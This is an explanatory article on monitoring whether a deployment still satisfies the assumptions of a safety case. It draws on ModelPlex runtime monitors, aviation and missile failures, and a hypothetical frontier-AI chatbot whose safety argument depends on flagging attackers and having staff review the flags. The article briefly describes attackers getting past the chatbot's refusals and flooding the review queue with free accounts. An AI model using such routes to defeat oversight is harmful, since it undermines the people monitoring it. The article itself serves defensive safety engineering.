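# Monitoring whether deployment still satisfies the assumptions of a safety case

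## What is a safety case, and why does it depend on assumptions about deployment?

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms write safety cases to justify running them, and a regulator or another reviewer then looks for faults in the reasoning. In recent years researchers and companies have proposed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The setting is part of the definition. The SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the reference work for a common way of diagramming such arguments, defines the broader "assurance case" as an argument that a system will operate as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". For example, a safety case for a lift carrying passengers does not show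 that the same lift is safe for carrying freight. Anyone who relies on a safety case after launch therefore has to know whether the setting is still the one its writers assumed.

John Rushby's *Runtime Certification* (2008) divides certification into claims, evidence and argument. The claims identify the harms and how much risk of them is acceptable. The evidence is the results of tests, analyses and reviews, and the argument explains why that evidence establishes the claims. Older certification regimes prescribe the tests but leave the claims and argument mostly implicit. Rushby gives the example of guidelines for aircraft software, which require a measure of test coverage without making clear whether the results should show that the testing was adequate, that the requirements were good, or that the software contains no unintended functions.

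A hypothetical company offers a chatbot to anyone with a free online account. An AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff, a set-up taken from a sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). The company claims that the chance of someone extracting instructions for a serious crime is acceptably low. Its evidence is a trial in which hired attackers needed at least three days of persistent attempts to get past the chatbot's refusals, and the assistant flagged every attacker on the first day. The company argues that staff read each flag within a day and close the account, so attackers lose access before they succeed.

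An assumption is a condition that the argument needs to be true but does not itself establish. The chatbot's case makes at least three assumptions: real attackers are no better than the hired ones (A₁), staff read each flag within a day (A₂), and a person whose account the company has closed does not open another (A₃). A₃ is doubtful because accounts are free. Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a manual for diagramming software, defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Some assumptions are unintentional, though, and the most damaging are often ones that nobody wrote down.

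Many assumptions concern who uses the deployed system, through which channels, and with what tools, computing budget and oversight. More testing before launch cannot remove the safety case's dependence on these assumptions, because conditions can change after the tests. For example, a spring trial that measured how long attackers took cannot establish how many reviewers will be on duty in autumn.

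### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. The Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 required every plant to have a licence, and a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case, according to *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a paper by an Australian offshore safety official. The process industries followed after an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people in 1974 and a 1976 environmental disaster at Seveso in Italy led to a European directive. From 1984, British manufacturers who handled dangerous substances had to write safety reports. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after 167 men died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. The method also spread to aviation and defence.

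In the regimes that Wilkinson describes, an operator commits an offence by running a facility in any way that departs from its accepted safety case. Inspectors still found that some installations did not match their safety cases, including well-run sites with poor safety cases and poor sites with flattering ones.

AI researchers began working seriously on safety cases in 2024. That year the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their safety frameworks, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and much of the prestige of safety cases but concentrated on the moment of release, whereas in older industries a safety case accompanies a system from design to decommissioning. This criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues than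 to most, because they ask developers to track indicators after deployment and update the case when conditions change, though they discuss this only briefly. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, writing from inside the Institute, state in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that full and correct safety cases for frontier systems are not yet possible.

Most of this work uses the definition from the 2024 paper, where Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is "safe enough in a given operational context". They require four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The scope is the range of conditions under which the case holds. It must specify the system and its intended deployment, state which later changes the case covers and which call for a new one, and record any further limits, such as an expiry date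 or an assumption that a safeguard resists attack. Their sketch allows a margin for one year of expected improvement in prompting and in scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out tasks), plus a margin for additional training. Once the system has used up these margins, the developer must prepare a new case. Improvement in other people's prompting is much harder to measure than elapsed time, and a written scope helps only if somebody can tell when the system has left it.

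### Rushby's logical form

Rushby gives the dependence on assumptions an exact form. Ideally, he proposes, the elements of a safety case would be theorems of the shape

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Here S is the system or its design, R is the requirement or claim, and A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions. The symbol ⊢ means that R can be proved from the assumptions and the description of the system. For the chatbot, S is the model with its refusals and its flagging assistant, and R is the claim that the risk is acceptably low.

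Rushby was arguing against colleagues who preferred the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a conclusion carries a qualifier such as "presumably" or "probably". He replied that the doubts in a safety case are mostly ignorance of facts, which people can state as hypotheses. For example, "the risk is probably low" becomes "if staff read each flag within a day, and the other assumptions hold, the risk is low". The uncertainty is as large as before, but people can now look for evidence that staff do read the flags, ask what might stop them and what would follow if they stopped, and in some cases check the assumption while the system runs.

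Suppose that A₂ fails because the reviewers fall behind. The theorem remains true, since it covers only cases where all the assumptions hold, but the company can no longer use it to conclude R. R may still be true, and inferring that it is false would be denying the antecedent. There may be no attackers that week, for example. A₂ may also be stricter than necessary. If the assistant flags attackers on the first day and they need at least three days to succeed, staff who take 36 hours to read a flag violate A₂ but still close the account in time. Rushby likewise points out that a violated assumption need not lead to a failure, because the situation at hand may not depend on it, and that a sharper analysis might have shown this beforehand. He therefore allows for mild responses, such as logging the violation, as well as immediate repair.

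The proof symbol is an idealisation for AI. A trial with hired attackers cannot prove that the risk of crime is low, and Buhl and colleagues note that evidence rarely proves a claim in a safety case with certainty. When an assumption fails, R may lose only part of its support, and estimating how much requires judgement.

### Wrong from the start, or wrong since

An assumption can be false when the developers write it down or become false later, and these two failures call for different checks.

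The safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX relied on an assumption that was wrong from the start. The aircraft had a control function, MCAS, that could push the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle to the airflow. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, explains that Boeing assumed pilots would respond in time if MCAS activated unintentionally. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating a faulty sensor, so the test pilots never experienced the shaking control column and the speed and altitude warnings that the same fault sets off. On the two flights that crashed, killing 346 people, and on the flight just before the first crash, the crews faced all of these together, and their responses differed from one another and from what Boeing had assumed.

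A monitor that compared current conditions with those at certification would have raised no alarm, because pilots had not changed. A useful monitor compares the assumption with what people actually do. The flight before the first crash had already provided evidence against the assumption.

The Patriot air defence system was designed on an assumption that was reasonable at the time but no longer held in the Gulf War. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, engineers had designed the system to move around Europe and operate for only a few hours at each location. In the Gulf War the US Army placed batteries in fixed positions and left them running. A rounding error in converting clock time grew with every hour of operation. After 8 hours the area of sky in which the radar searched for its target had shifted by 20 per cent, and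 after about 20 hours the system could no longer track a Scud missile. The battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had run for over 100 hours, and its search area had shifted by about 687 metres, when a Scud struck a barracks there on 25 February 1991 and killed 28 Americans.

Two weeks earlier, the Army had received Israeli data that showed the shift after 8 hours of operation. Officials presumed that no one else ran the system for so long. They prepared a correction, but it reached Dhahran a day late, and they warned users against "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the error, but there was no clock with a set limit to show when a restart was due.

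Besides oversights and unanticipated circumstances, Rushby names a third source of trouble, "software aging", in which the software stays the same while its environment changes. The term comes from Parnas's 1994 conference talk *Software Aging*, which also used it for the damage done by careless modifications. Parnas's example of software that had aged without modification was a program he wrote in 1960. It would still do its job perfectly if he could find the right computer, but nobody would want it: "That software has aged even though nobody has touched it." Parnas had dissatisfied users in mind, whereas Rushby applies the idea to safety, where an unchanged program can become dangerous. The Patriot is an imperfect example because the Army modified its software six times during the conflict.

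The first Ariane 5 rocket is a purer example. Its engineers reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4 with nearly the same software. The new rocket gained horizontal speed much faster, and about 37 seconds into the flight, a number derived from that speed became too large for the software to convert to a 16-bit format. The unit shut down, its identical backup having failed the same way a moment earlier, and the rocket veered off course and broke up. The engineers had left this conversion unprotected because they reasoned that the value was physically limited or had a large margin. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes the assumption as agreed among the project partners but "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The Board concluded that the mismatch with the new flight path would have come to light if the unit's specification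 had stated its operating limits.

### Behaviour, anomalies and assumptions

Rushby separates three things that one can monitor while a system runs. The most familiar is the system's behaviour. In his scheme, monitoring behaviour means checking safety properties, which state that something bad does not happen. He recommends choosing properties close to the danger. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flamed out although other tanks held plenty of fuel, because a computer's correct commands never reached the pumps. A property of the kind he recommends would be that the pumps run at least once an hour.

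One can also watch for unusual events in general. Rushby suggests recording how software behaves during testing and raising an alarm when it later departs from that pattern. This needs no list of assumptions, but the alarm is hard to interpret because it may indicate a real fault or only a situation that nobody tested.

An assumption monitor is any check, automatic or procedural, that an assumption of the safety case still holds. ModelPlex, a method for formally verified physical systems, generates automatic checks. A manager who counts reviewers every Monday is also monitoring an assumption, if the safety case relies on having enough of them. Rushby expects assumption monitors to give early warning, and checks on safety properties to give more definite signs of trouble.

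Monitoring a chatbot's outputs can miss a failed assumption. Suppose that in October two of the company's three reviewers leave, and flags begin to wait five days for a reader. The company grades a sample of the chatbot's answers every night and finds nothing harmful. Traffic looks the same as in September, so the anomaly detector raises no alert. Every output is acceptable for weeks, even though A₂ is false the whole time. Then a determined attacker starts on a Monday. The assistant raises a flag the same day, the attacker gets the instructions on Thursday, and a reviewer opens the flag on Saturday. The nightly grading could at best have caught the harmful answer after the chatbot had given it. The company could have detected the failure in October, without reading any conversations, by recording when the assistant raised each flag and when somebody opened it.

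Conversely, if the hired attackers were not very good, a stranger might get through on the first afternoon. The timestamps would then look normal, and only a check on the chatbot's answers could catch the breach.

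## How does a model-compliance monitor check the world against a proof?

For some physical systems, engineers can write out Rushby's ideal theorem in full and have a computer check the proof. But the theorem is about a mathematical model, and the real system may not match it, because a valve can stick or a pump can run fast. Mitsch and Platzer (2014) introduced a method for detecting such mismatches in the conference paper *ModelPlex*, and Mitsch and Platzer (2016) extended it in a journal article of the same name. The method produces model-compliance monitors, which check while the system runs whether observed events are ones the verified model allows, so that the proof still applies.

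### A tank that never overflows on paper

Mitsch and Platzer explain the method with a water tank. Software measures the water level at intervals and sets the flow, which is positive when water enters and negative when it drains. The tank's capacity is m, the current level is x, the flow is f, and the longest time between two decisions is ε. For example, the tank might hold 10 litres, with the level at 9.5 litres and at most one second between decisions.

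The model alternates between a control step and a physical step. In the control step, the software picks any flow f between −1 and (m − x)/ε litres per second. The lower limit is the fastest the outlet can drain, and the upper limit is the flow that would exactly fill the remaining space before the next decision. If half a litre of space remains and the next decision is one second away, the software may let in at most 0.5 litres per second. In the physical step, the level changes at the rate f, so after t seconds it is x + f·t, and at most ε seconds pass before the software decides again.

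The model doesn't specify which of the permitted flows the software chooses. The proof covers all of them, so engineers can install a more sophisticated control program without proving anything new, as long as it stays within the limits.

The theorem has the form

φ → [α*]ψ

Here α is one round of control followed by physics, and the star means any number of rounds. Both the starting condition φ and the safety condition ψ require a level between 0 and m, and φ also requires a positive ε. The square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula means that if the tank starts at a safe level and every round goes as modelled, the level stays safe. The proof is by induction over rounds. In each round, at most (m − x)/ε litres enter per second for at most ε seconds, so the inflow never exceeds the m − x litres of free space.

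In Rushby's scheme, ψ is the claim R, φ is one of the assumptions, and α contains the others. The proof assumes that the software picks a permitted flow, that the level changes by exactly the flow multiplied by the time, and that the next decision comes within a second.

### Why an overflow alarm comes too late

Monitoring the safety condition ψ would detect a problem too late, because water is already on the floor by the time the level exceeds 10 litres.

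Mitsch and Platzer also reject the more promising option of monitoring the invariant, the condition that the induction carries from one round to the next. The proof guarantees the controller's safety only from states in which the invariant holds, so once the invariant fails, there is no guarantee about what the controller does next. For the tank, the invariant is also no stricter than the safety condition. It describes only what stays the same when the model runs, so checking it doesn't show whether the real tank behaves like the model.

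Suppose the level is 9.5 litres and faulty software opens the inlet to 3 litres per second. The safety condition and the invariant both hold at that moment, but they fail a sixth of a second later, and the next measurement may be a second away.

ModelPlex compares each pair of consecutive measurements to check whether the model allows a transition from the earlier state to the later one. It therefore detects a transition the model doesn't allow, even if both states are safe.

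### From a proof to four lines of arithmetic

Doing this check directly would be slow, because a computer would have to search through possible flows and solve differential equations during every round. Mitsch and Platzer move that work to the design stage, where they give a theorem prover the formula

⟨α*⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

The angle brackets mean "after at least one possible run", and the plus signs mark the values observed at the end of a round. The formula therefore states that some run of the model leads from the earlier measurement to the later one. It is false for many pairs of measurements, so the prover cannot prove it in general. It simplifies the formula as far as it can:

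1. It drops the star, because it is enough if a single round explains each pair.
2. It turns "pick any flow" into "there is a flow f between −1 and (m − x)/ε such that the rest holds".
3. It solves the differential equation, which gives a level of x + f·T after T seconds.
4. It puts the observed flow f⁺ and the observed duration t⁺ in place of the unknown f and T.
5. It reduces conditions that must hold throughout the round to conditions on its beginning and end.

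What remains is a short test:

- −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε
- x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺
- 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε
- x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0

These four lines are the parts of the proof that depend on what actually happens. The monitor fills in the measurements, and if all four lines are true, it has completed the proof for that round. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, describes ModelPlex the same way, as a method that lets engineers finish a proof at runtime by plugging in concrete measurements.

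Evaluating such a test takes time proportional to its length, whereas deciding whether a formula of this kind holds for all values can take doubly exponential time. Rounding errors, like those that disabled the Patriot battery at Dhahran, can also affect the monitor. Mitsch and Platzer therefore represent each number by a lower and an upper bound, so that rounding can make the monitor too strict but never too lenient.

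Deriving the test by machine also prevents mistakes. Mitsch and Platzer point out two that a person could easily make with the tank. One is to require t⁺ = 0 because the model sets a clock to zero at the start of each round, although the clock has been running since. The other is to check that the level is non-negative at only the start or only the end of the round.

### Checking the controller as well as the world

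ModelPlex monitors the controller's behaviour as well as the proof's assumptions about the environment. The first line of the test checks the controller's choice, the second the physics and the third the timing. Fulton and Platzer likewise explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018) that the full monitor passes a round only if the controller chose an allowed action and the observed physics matched the equations. The control software is usually unverified, so its good behaviour is also an assumption of the proof.

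The full test, called the model monitor, runs at the start of each cycle and checks the cycle that has just ended. By then a bad command may have been acting on the valves for a second, so ModelPlex adds a controller monitor, which runs after the software has chosen a flow and before the valves receive it. This monitor needs little more than the first line of the test. If the chosen flow is not allowed, the system discards it and uses a default action that the engineers have proved safe.

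The prediction monitor also runs before the command takes effect, but it allows for the system behaving differently from the model. It checks whether any deviation up to a stated size could make the system unsafe before the next measurement. If so, a fail-safe controller takes over, even if the command would be safe when the system followed the model exactly.

The right response depends on which part of the theorem has failed. In the course slides *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, Platzer suggests turning the system off if the starting condition does not hold, and overriding the controller if it makes a forbidden choice. If the physical model fails, the system must use its best fallback, because it cannot override physics.

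Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank whose controller made a decision every two seconds to show why the monitors complement one another. At four seconds, the controller monitor caught an unsafe command and drained the tank. The model monitor would also have caught that command, but one cycle later. Between 12 and 14 seconds, a small extra inflow disturbed the level, and the model monitor caught it at the next measurement. The controller monitor could not have detected the inflow because the command was permitted.

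### Three ways for a round to go wrong

Suppose the 10-litre tank holds 9.5 litres and the software picks a flow of 0.4 litres per second. This is below the limit of 0.5, so the controller monitor allows it. If everything goes as modelled, the tank holds 9.9 litres one second later.

Suppose that the sensor reads 9.97 instead. The flow was allowed and the measurement came on time, but the model predicts 9.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 9.9, so the physics assumption has failed. An alarm on the safety condition would have stayed off because the tank has not overflowed. The mismatch doesn't show whether the inlet delivers too much or the sensor is wrong, but the warning is useful either way. If the inlet is at fault and the software keeps using the model, it may next choose a flow of 0.03, which should exactly fill the tank. If the inlet again delivers 0.07 litres too much, the level would reach 10.07 litres.

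A real tank never matches an equation exactly, so a monitor that required an exact match would constantly raise alarms. Mitsch and Platzer therefore put the expected errors into the model before proving it safe. In one version, the clock may run slow by up to a known amount, and the real inflow may exceed the commanded inflow by up to a known factor. The monitor then accepts any measurement that errors within those limits could explain. Allowing for these errors means the software has to fill the tank more cautiously.

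If instead the tank behaves exactly as modelled but the next cycle comes after 1.5 seconds, the level is 10.1 litres. The flow was allowed and the level matches the model (9.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 10.1), so only the timing assumption has failed. The model monitor runs in the same late cycle, so this time it reports the failure after the overflow. A separate timer set to one second, of a kind the Patriot battery lacked, would have gone off at 9.9 litres, a quarter of a second before the tank was full.

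Finally, suppose the engineers know the real flow may exceed the commanded flow by up to 0.2 litres per second. A command of 0.4 could then produce a flow of 0.6 and a level of 10.1 litres. The prediction monitor therefore rejects 0.4 and permits at most 0.3, because 0.3 + 0.2 reaches the limit of 0.5. If the software had chosen 0.3 in the round with the unexplained 0.07, the level would have ended at 9.87 litres.

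### What the monitors guarantee, and on what conditions

Mitsch and Platzer prove a theorem about each monitor. For the model monitor, they show that if the system starts in a state that satisfies φ and every pair of consecutive measurements passes the test, then the latest state satisfies ψ. This holds because each passing pair corresponds to a possible run of the model, these runs join into one longer run, and the original proof covers every run of the model. The guarantee covers the current run up to the latest measurement, and the prediction monitor extends it to the next one.

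That extension depends on bounded deviation, which means the real physics must stay within a known distance of the modelled physics. Nobody observes the tank between measurements, so if the inflow could jump to any value, the tank could overflow before the next measurement "no matter how hard a controller tries". Without a bound, the monitors still detect a departure from the model at the next measurement, but the fallback can then only limit the damage.

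ModelPlex takes the bound as given. In practice, engineers who know the pump and the pipes have to supply it, so the bound is another assumption. Observation can refute it much more easily than confirm it. A single round with an excess of 0.3 litres per second disproves a bound of 0.2, but even after a thousand rounds below 0.2, the bound could still fail when the pump wears out.

The guarantee also depends on accurate sensors. The test uses measured values, so a sensor that reads 9.5 when the level is 9.9 can hide a danger. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) addresses this problem. Measurements must also be frequent enough, as the late cycle showed.

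The monitor must also check any quantity that the model treats as fixed, such as the tank's capacity m, unless that quantity is sure to stay constant. If someone installs a 9-litre tank and leaves m set to 10, every round can pass the test while the tank overflows. Water temperature can vary freely because neither the model nor the safety condition includes it. The engineers of Ariane 5 made a mistake similar to the one with the tank when they reused a navigation unit.

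The last condition is that a verified fallback starts early enough. For the tank, the fallback is to drain at full speed, which the model permits whenever there is water to drain. This works well if it starts at 9.97 litres, but at 10.1 litres it can only stop the spill from growing.

A monitor can raise an alarm while the system is still safe, as it did at 9.97 litres. Some of the prover's simplifications can also make the test reject a round that the model allows. Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent alarms as a sign that the model is inadequate and needs revision. ModelPlex can therefore expose assumptions that were wrong from the start, as Boeing's were about its pilots.

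### Trials on cars, trains and robots

Mitsch and Platzer tried the method on the tank and on four models from earlier research: adaptive cruise control (which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead), motorway speed limits, the European train control system, and a ground robot that avoids obstacles. For each model, the table gives the size of the model and of its safety proof, the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in the controller monitor, and the time taken to derive that monitor with the faster of two automatic procedures.

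| System | Variables and function symbols in model | Steps in safety proof | Operators in controller monitor | Seconds to derive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 5 | 38 | 12 | 0.3 |
| Cruise control | 11 | 969 | 78 | 3.3 |
| Speed limit | 9 | 410 | 163 | 2.1 |
| Ground robot | 14 | 3,350 | 108 | 23.4 |
| Train control | 16 | 193 | 153 (older software) | not given |

A modern processor can easily evaluate a controller monitor with 163 operators. Monitors that also check the physics were harder to derive, and this check on the world, the most distinctive part of ModelPlex, was also its least developed in 2016. The newer software produced a full model monitor only for the tank. The older software also produced them for cruise control and speed limits, but this took a good deal of manual work, and the monitors had 1,111 and 19,850 operators. Mitsch and Platzer derived a prediction monitor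 only for the tank.

These figures are about producing monitors, not how often real cars or trains deviate from their models or how many false alarms a driver would get. The only monitored run in the article is of the simulated tank.

Later work brought the method to hardware. ModelPlex produces formulas about real numbers, which a computer cannot execute exactly, and a programmer who translates them by hand may introduce errors. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built a chain of verified tools that carries the guarantee from the model down to machine code. The guarantee still depends on the physical environment matching the model, which monitors check at runtime. According to the project page, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, the team tested the code on a small ground robot and in a simulator. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*,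 Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) used these tools for robots that drive from point to point, and proved that the robots stay safe and reach their goals.

### Controllers that learn

The proof covers every permitted choice, so ModelPlex works the same way whether a person wrote the controller or a machine learned it. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) therefore treats AI as another unverified implementation. The simplest approach is to train a system without restrictions and have the monitors check its actions during use.

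Fulton and Platzer also use the monitors during reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. As long as the model monitor passes, the program may choose only actions that the controller monitor allows. They prove that this restriction keeps the program safe, both during and after learning, if the model is accurate.

One test of this approach used a simulated car that follows another along a straight road. After 100,000 training steps, the car was started from each of 12,848 positions. It never crashed with the monitors, whereas a car trained in the ordinary way crashed in 10,492 runs. But the monitored car fell too far behind in 12,375 runs and kept a steady distance in only 473, compared with 72 for the ordinary car. The proof rules out only collisions, which a car can easily avoid by braking too much.

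In another experiment, Fulton and Platzer deliberately made the model wrong by shifting the distance between the cars with a probability of 5 per cent. When the model monitor detects that events contradict the model, their system lets the program take any action, even one that the controller monitor forbids. They allow this because the list of safe actions came from that model. The theorem gives no guarantee in this situation, but after 100,000 training steps the car crashed from five positions, compared with 10,561 for ordinary learning. Rewarding the program for returning to conditions that the model describes helped at larger disturbances, reducing crashes from 41 to 34 at a disturbance rate of 50 per cent.

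Relying on a single model is fragile, so *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) uses a set of candidate models, each with its own proof. The program takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, and it discards a candidate as soon as an observation contradicts it. It therefore begins cautiously and can take more actions as it rules out candidates. In a simulated cruise-control task with 1,000 training episodes, it had no crashes, compared with 204 for the 2018 method. The guarantee requires that one of the original candidates is accurate. If none is, the program may discard them all.

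Researchers have since combined such monitors with other techniques. For example, *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-Following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2021) proposes a monitor that checks short-term and long-term safety together for a vehicle with a learned controller.

### Safety cases that contain no proof

A safety case for a chatbot has no equivalent of the tank's equation. Nobody can list every safe sequence of messages, account openings and staff decisions, so nobody can derive a test from such a list by theorem proving. Some of the method still applies to chatbots.

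A monitor can look for the first event that contradicts the argument, instead of waiting for harm. It can also keep the conditions separate, as the four lines of the tank's test do, so that an alarm shows which one failed and what kind of response it needs. Checks in a deployment can run late, as the tank's cycle can. If a manager who counts reviewers every Monday falls ill, something other than the manager should detect that the count is overdue.

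A rough version of the prediction monitor can be applied to a safety case. The hypothetical company's safety case assumes that staff read each flag within a day (A₂). Suppose that reviewers read 300 flags a day in order of arrival and that about 300 new ones come in. A new flag waits at most a day if the queue holds no more than 300. This morning it holds 240, so A₂ is true and should still be true tomorrow. But if 100 more flags than usual might arrive today, the queue could grow to 340, and a new flag would then wait about 27 hours. Following the prediction monitor's approach, the company should call in another reviewer now, while A₂ still holds.

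The weak point of this calculation is the figure of 100. An engineer can look up or measure a pump's maximum output, but flags come from people, and an attacker who knows about the queue could flood it by opening hundreds of free accounts. The company can choose a bound from past experience, but no physical limit ensures that it will hold, and without a reliable bound the prediction monitor loses its guarantee.

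For the chatbot, a passed test also no longer implies safety. When the tank's monitors pass a round and the theorems' conditions hold, the level is safe. When all three of the chatbot's assumptions hold, the company can conclude only that its argument still applies. Monitoring can keep that argument up to date, but it can't make the argument stronger than it was at launch.

The chatbot's list of assumptions may also be incomplete, because it contains only the three that somebody thought of. For the tank, the theorem prover guarantees that the test includes everything needed to show that a round complies with the model. The tank's proof still has unstated assumptions, such as the correct setting for its capacity, but the model makes clear where the proof ends, whereas two careful readers of a prose argument may disagree about what it assumes.

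Of the chatbot's assumptions, A₂ is the most like the tank's, because two timestamps show whether staff read a flag in time. There is no sensor for A₁, the assumption that real attackers are no better than the hired ones. And if the company responds to a failure by closing registration or switching the chatbot off, it has no proof that this fallback is safe, whereas the engineers have one for draining the tank.

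Some parts of an AI deployment do have exact rules. Suppose a company lets an AI agent read files in one folder and make at most 50 web requests per task. Software can check each action against these rules before carrying it out, much as the controller monitor checks a flow before the valves receive it. Engineers might even prove that the permission system enforces the rules, but the safety case would still need an argument that 50 requests are too few to do serious harm.

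## What can be done when an assumption cannot be observed directly?

On 1 August 2005, the crew of a Boeing 777 climbing out of Perth saw a low-airspeed warning. The display then indicated that the aircraft was close to both its maximum speed and its stalling speed. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, and the indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot, and the crew returned to Perth and landed safely.

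The autopilot had been acting on false readings from a unit that measures the aircraft's motion with six accelerometers. Rushby uses the incident to show that engineers cannot monitor every assumption. The unit's restart software assumed that at most one accelerometer was faulty, but two were. A monitor for this assumption would have to identify which accelerometers are faulty, and Rushby remarks that fault tolerance would be easy if this were always possible.

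The ATSB's official investigation report, *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), complicates his example. It found that accelerometer 5 had failed in June 2001, and that the unit had detected the fault and stopped using that accelerometer's readings. A maintenance computer recorded the failure, but the unit's software did not check that record when it started up. When accelerometer 6 failed in 2005, about a second before the upset, the unit excluded it and began using number 5 again. The number of known faults had therefore been available for four years. Boeing told the investigators that airlines decided whether to replace a unit in this condition on economic grounds, not safety grounds.

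Johnson and Holloway argue in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* that software that tolerates faults can also hide them from crews and maintenance staff. Engineers should therefore look for records that nobody reads before calling an assumption unobservable. But Rushby's general point still holds, because a fault no one has detected leaves no record. For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) recommend in *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* recording the doubt in the safety case. If a system tolerates two faults, its developers should estimate how likely a third is and what it would do, and state whether they accept that risk.

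### Watching for unfamiliar behaviour

Instead of monitoring the assumption, Rushby uses an anomaly detector to compare the software's behaviour with records from testing. These records show which points in the program follow one another and which relations between its variables always hold.

Security researchers developed this idea to detect intruders and viruses, and they often derive the normal pattern by analysing the program's code. That would not work here because a false assumption, unlike a virus, is already part of the original code, so the analysis would treat its effects as normal. Test records are a better source for the normal pattern because engineers would have fixed any faulty behaviour that appeared in the tests. The 777's certification tests never included the sequence that led to the upset (an accelerometer failing with high readings, a restart, then a second large failure),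 so a monitor of this kind might have detected it. Rushby proposes the method but does not report a trial.

Its drawback is false alarms. Rushby recommends logging an anomaly instead of acting on it when the more likely explanation is a situation that is untested but harmless. He cites American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, whose display system treated a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset itself. The roll was real, and the reset blanked the displays while the pilots were trying to recover from a major upset.

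### Sensors and actuators that are slightly off

Compliance monitors can also work with imprecise information, as long as engineers know how imprecise it is. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends ModelPlex to sensors with bounded errors and to actuators that carry out commands inexactly. The extended monitor passes a round if at least one set of possible true values within the known margins would explain the readings.

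For an actuator, a monitor can check whether some disturbance permitted by the safety case would explain the observed effect. For example, a car's software cannot measure wheel slip directly, but it can compare the acceleration it commanded with the change in speed.

Suppose the level sensor in the 10-litre tank can be off by up to 0.1 litres. It reads 9.5, so the true level is between 9.4 and 9.6. If the software closes the inlet, the model predicts no change in the level, and the next reading can be anything from 9.3 to 9.7.

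The monitor needs only one possible explanation for the readings, but the controller must be safe for every possible true level. With an exact sensor, the controller could let in 0.5 litres over the next second. With this sensor, it must hold back 0.1 litres because the level may already be 9.6. It must hold back another 0.2 litres because the next reading may be 0.1 too high, and the controller will again have to allow for a true level 0.1 above the reading. It can therefore let in only 0.2 litres. Mitsch and Platzer's safety theorem requires a controller with this kind of margin.

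Comparing only consecutive readings can miss slow changes. Suppose the closed inlet leaks 0.07 litres a second and the readings, which happen to be exact, are 9.50, 9.57, 9.64 and 9.71. Each consecutive pair passes because sensor error could explain a difference of up to 0.2. But the first reading implies a level of at most 9.60 and the last a level of at least 9.61, which contradicts the model, where the level stays constant. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add an estimator that carries the range of possible true values forward from round to round. It would raise an alarm at the fourth reading, and it needs to store only the two ends of the range.

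In simulations of 50 rounds, with results averaged over 100 runs, monitors with exact sensors classified every round correctly, even when the actuators were disturbed. With uncertain sensors on the water tank, 94 per cent of the rounds that the monitor passed complied, and it passed 93 per cent of all compliant rounds.

All of this also assumes that no sensor is off by more than its stated margin. Accelerometer 5 on the 777 would have violated that assumption. Mitsch and Platzer leave such faults to separate software that combines readings from several sensors and corrects outliers.

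A company could apply a crude version of the same reasoning to the assumption in the chatbot's safety case that real attackers are no better than the hired ones (A₁). The hired attackers needed at least three days to get past the refusals. If somebody does it in an afternoon, they are probably more skilled than the hired attackers, which would make A₁ false. But the company can't apply this test to attackers whom the flagging assistant misses.

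### Confidence composition

When the evidence is indirect, a monitor can give a probability that an assumption holds instead of a yes or no. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for combining such probabilities, aimed at vehicles controlled by neural networks.

In their method, engineers first verify the system under explicit assumptions and write a logical formula over those assumptions that is sufficient for safety. If safety requires both A₁ and A₂, the formula is A₁ ∧ A₂, where ∧ means "and". If either of two redundant sensors is enough, it is A₁ ∨ A₂, where ∨ means "or". To find sufficient assumptions, Ruchkin and colleagues divide the possible starting states and model parameters into small boxes, try to verify each box, and keep those for which verification succeeds.

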